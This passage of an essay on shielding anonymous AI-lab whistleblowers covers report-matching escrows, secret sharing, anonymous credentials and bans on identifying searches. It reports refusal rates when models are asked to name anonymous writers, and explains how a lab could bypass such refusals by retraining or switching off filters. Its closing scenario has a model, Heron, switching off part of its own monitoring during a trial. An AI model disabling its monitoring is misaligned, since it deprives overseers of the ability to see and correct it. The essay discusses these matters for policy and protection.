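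Neither depositor learns the other's identity unless both agree. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, told Time that a group of former Microsoft employees had benefited from acting together because the company couldn't immediately tell who had supplied the information, so it couldn't target one person. But the lawyers hold a key to the reports, and an opponent could sue to obtain it.

Matching has been rare. According to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 deposits in the safe, and found at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away. For now, the safe seems more useful as a route to a lawyer than as a way to find allies.

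Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a prototype that doesn't depend on one trusted key holder. The lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* explains its Rendezvous Protocol. Mara's computer encrypts her report for a chosen recipient, splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to independent servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports with the same company and issue type have arrived. The recipient then reassembles and decrypts them.

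A computer can split a secret among three servers so that any two can recover it. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The computer picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each server one point on the line $y=7+3x$. The heights at $x=1$, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and its height at $x=0$ is the secret. One point alone fits lines with many different heights at $x=0$, so a single server can't recover the secret. Real systems use a more secure version of the same arithmetic.

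*Finding Safety in Numbers* (2018) applies this kind of splitting to the reporter's identity as well. Each person proves who they are when they file, but no minority of the escrows can learn their identity. Once enough reports match, a majority of the escrows can reveal the names to the authority that will investigate. This discourages false reports, including any an employer might file to find out whether a real one is waiting. The drawback is that Mara's report is no longer anonymous to the authority, only confidential.

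These systems suit repeated misconduct by one person. Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019) designed theirs to match accusations against the same individual, and Psst modelled its safe loosely on a tool that helps college students report repeat perpetrators of sexual assault. A shortened safety test has no label as obvious as a person's name. Mara might tag it "AI safety" and a colleague might tag it "misleading the public", so their reports would not be matched. A system that compares only tags could also match two unrelated complaints tagged "AI safety" and release both. Gibson has sketched a version in which a closed language model compares the reports themselves, so that no person reads them before a match. This might solve the labelling problem, but it isn't in use yet.

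The number of people who know about a problem matters even more. In the invented example below, each person who knows has a 10% chance of filing a report, independently of the others. The table gives the probability that enough other reports match Mara's.

| People who know, including Mara | Needs one other report | Needs two other reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 5% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% |

A match gives Mara a second witness and makes it harder for the company to blame one disgruntled employee, but it doesn't hide her well in the group of five either. If the lab learns that two of the five reported, each has a 40% chance of being one of them, up from 20% with a single reporter.

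None of these escrows alters her prose. When the recipient opens the report, they see every sentence as she typed it.

### Proving employment without a name

A recipient who doesn't know Mara's name may doubt that she works at the lab. ASML built three tools to prove that she does. The first checks that she is on the company's network while hiding that she is contacting Psst. This seems to conflict with Psst's advice to stay off work devices and networks.

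The second tool, a browser extension, confirms that her LinkedIn account lists a verified work email address, without collecting her name. The third gives her a unique grocery list to email from her work address. A server checks the digital signature that the company's email system adds to outgoing messages and looks for the list in the text. The employer may keep a copy of the email, though a grocery list looks harmless, and the server presumably sees her address. The LinkedIn tool seems safer for someone still at the company because she doesn't have to send anything from work.

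Anonymous credentials separate the identity check from the report more completely. An issuer first confirms that Mara works at the lab. Her computer generates a secret number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised version without seeing the number. Later, her computer can prove that it holds a signed number without revealing which one. To stop her from signing the same petition twice, it also calculates a tag:

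$$t=H(s,p)$$

Here $s$ is her secret number, $p$ identifies the petition, and $H$ is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If she signs the same petition again, she produces the same tag, and the system rejects the second signature. Her tag changes with each petition, so nobody can link her signatures on different petitions.

In a group signature scheme, a manager gives each member a private signing key. Anyone can check a signature against the group's single public key and learn that a member signed, but not which one. In many such schemes, the manager can identify the signer if there is a dispute. If Mara's lab were the manager in one of those schemes, it could identify her.

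IPTF, a privacy group in the Ethereum blockchain project, points out that pressure to reveal names falls on whoever checks people's identities. This applies to both public petitions and lists of employees who want to organise. Someone who checks credentials instead of identities has no list of names to hand over. But the credential hides Mara only among the people who have one. If only 12 of the 800 employees collect one, she is one of 12, so it would be much better to give one to every new employee automatically.

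Even if Mara attaches a perfect proof of employment to her 600-word memo, a language model can compare the memo with her other writing. The proof also helps the searcher slightly by confirming that the author is on the staff list.

### Rules for the searcher

A company can also adopt a written ban on such searches, such as "Nobody may try to find out who made an anonymous report, including by comparing writing, searching messages or asking an AI model." An exception for emergencies would need approval from someone independent. None of the lab policies described earlier is known to contain such a ban.

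The closest example is Barclays, which regulators required to report each year on attempts to identify whistleblowers. That case showed that a ban on such attempts should apply whether or not the company thinks the complaint has merit, and should cover letters that arrive outside the official channel.

A ban has little force unless somebody can detect violations. One design would require anyone who wants to search staff messages to give a reason and get approval from outside the security department. The system would log the search terms, the results and any text that someone pastes into the company's AI models. An outside auditor would then check the log and report to the board.

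Random checks would miss many violations. If the auditor reads one search in 20, a manager who makes a single forbidden search has a 5% chance of being caught, and one who makes 20 has a 64% chance. Checking every search that contains wording from a known report would be more effective. A manager could still paste the report into a chatbot on a personal phone, which no company log would record.

Such a log could also help Mara in court if she loses her job, because it may show that someone searched for the memo's author before anyone criticised her work.

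Deleting messages early limits what a search can find. If the company deletes chat messages after 30 days, it has about 3,700 words of Mara's to compare with the memo, instead of the 45,000 she writes in a year. It would still have her reports, her design documents and anything she had published. Deletion could also destroy the messages in which managers agreed to shorten the test, and a company that expects a lawsuit may have a legal duty to keep them. The company should keep the search log for years, because a whistleblower may need it long after the search.

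### Why model refusals don't bind a lab

AI companies can train their models to refuse to name anonymous writers, but Desai and colleagues found that how often a model refuses depends on how users access it. When they sent 1,258 Reddit comments to Fable 5.2, it gave no answer for 323 (26%) through Claude Code, but only 14 (1.1%) through the programming interface. Of those 14, Anthropic's systems blocked three and the model refused the other 11 in writing.

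In 162 answers across the main tests, Fable 5.2 either refused in writing or concluded that the author was anonymous. Only 50 of these answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

Desai and colleagues, who told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication, suggest that developers make models refuse more requests to identify writers. The Claude Code result shows that this is possible. More refusals would deter curious outsiders and some colleagues, who mostly use ordinary chat products. They would also stop Mara from testing whether a model recognises her own memo, because the model can't verify who is asking.

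A model that refuses to identify anonymous writers won't protect them from a lab that controls it. The refusals come from the lab's own training, instructions and filters, so the lab can train a copy that answers, switch off a filter or use an older version. It may not need to ask who wrote a memo, because a leak-tracing tool like the one OpenAI reportedly uses makes requests that look like ordinary document searches. An employer without its own model can download one. A refusal rule would bind a lab only if outsiders could inspect how it uses its models internally.

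### Should dissent depend on anonymity?

Legal rights are a more durable protection than anonymity, which weakens with each new AI model. Investigators can also do more with a report if they know who wrote it, because they can ask her how she learned about the problem and call her as a witness. An open complaint leaves no doubt that the company knew who made it.

Alternatively, Mara could give her name to a trusted outsider who keeps it from the lab, while strong laws protect colleagues who object openly. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* proposed a similar combination of an anonymous process, a "culture of open criticism" and a promise not to retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed.

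The main objection is that legal protection usually comes after the harm. A court may award Mara her lost pay two years after her dismissal, but until then she has no salary and may struggle to find another job in a small field. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, which matters in the San Francisco Bay Area because spouses often both work in AI. Mark MacGann, now publicly known as the source of a leak of more than 100,000 Uber records, advises people to stay anonymous. Being a named whistleblower "completely transforms your life", he said in a discussion that GIJN reported. The vast majority of Psst's new clients also want to stay anonymous.

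Some protection can come earlier. A California court can order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues, and the FAA offers pilots immunity before they report anything. The FAA can offer that immunity because it is the body that would otherwise penalise them. But Mara is afraid of her employer, which could give her a dull project or a lukewarm reference, and no regulator can give her immunity from that.

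The right balance probably depends on the person. A well-known safety researcher whom Fable 5.2 would recognise from a page of prose gains little by leaving their name off and more from strong legal protection. An engineer who has published nothing is still hard for outsiders to identify, and would lose that protection by signing. Both would benefit if the recipient of their report had to keep their names secret. Luskin argues that whistleblowers need explicit guarantees of both anonymity and confidentiality, and criticises SB 53 for being much clearer about anonymity than about confidentiality.

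### A report that five people could have written

Suppose Heron switched off part of its own monitoring during a trial, and the lab left this out of a safety report to a regulator. Five people know: Mara, two other engineers, their manager and a safety lead. Mara decides to report the omission through a system that combines the best of these designs.

She uses her own laptop and proves that she works at the lab by using a credential that every employee has. She fills in a form, and an independent recipient holds her report for 30 days in case a colleague files another, but nobody does. The recipient then interviews her, writes a three-sentence summary, lets her correct it and sends it to the regulator. The lab bans attempts to identify anyone who files a report, and it logs searches of staff messages.

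The lab never sees her prose or any record of her contact with the recipient. What it can infer now depends on what the regulator asks. Suppose the regulator always audits the lab after a report, and also audits it at random in 10% of quarters without one. The lab thinks there is a 5% chance of a report in any quarter. If the regulator asks for all monitoring records, the probability that somebody reported is

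$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.10}\approx34\%$$

Dividing this equally among five people gives Mara a probability of 7%. If the regulator asks about the missing incident, the lab can be almost certain that somebody reported it, and her probability rises to 20%. If she also objected to the omission in a meeting, and her manager thinks this makes her ten times as likely to have reported it as any of the others, her probability rises to 10 out of 14, or 71%.

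| What the lab knows | Probability that Mara reported |
|---|---|
| The regulator wants all monitoring records | 7% |
| The regulator asks about the missing incident | 20% |
| The regulator asks about the incident, and Mara had objected | 71% |

The combined design does little to change the last figure. The recipient could remove more facts from the summary, but the complaint is about the omission, so the regulator will eventually have to ask about it. A manager may also remember the meeting, which a ban on searches can't prevent. Even without that meeting, the lab could move all five people to other projects and call it a reorganisation. The protections also delay the report, and Heron may have launched during the 30 days it waited for a match.

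Mara would be safer if more people knew about the monitoring failure, and this would help her more than better encryption. If the lab had to notify all 120 covered employees whenever a model's monitoring failed, any of them could have noticed the omission. Even given her earlier objection, the probability that she was the source would then be about 8% instead of 71%. Labs may resist because they have been restricting access to sensitive information for security reasons, but a short notice that monitoring failed needn't contain anything useful to a thief.

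Without such a rule, Mara should assume that her manager will guess that it was her. She could ask a lawyer whether to put her objection in writing, under her own name, before she goes to the regulator. A signed objection would make her an even more likely suspect, but if the lab then punished her, she could at least prove that it knew she had objected.
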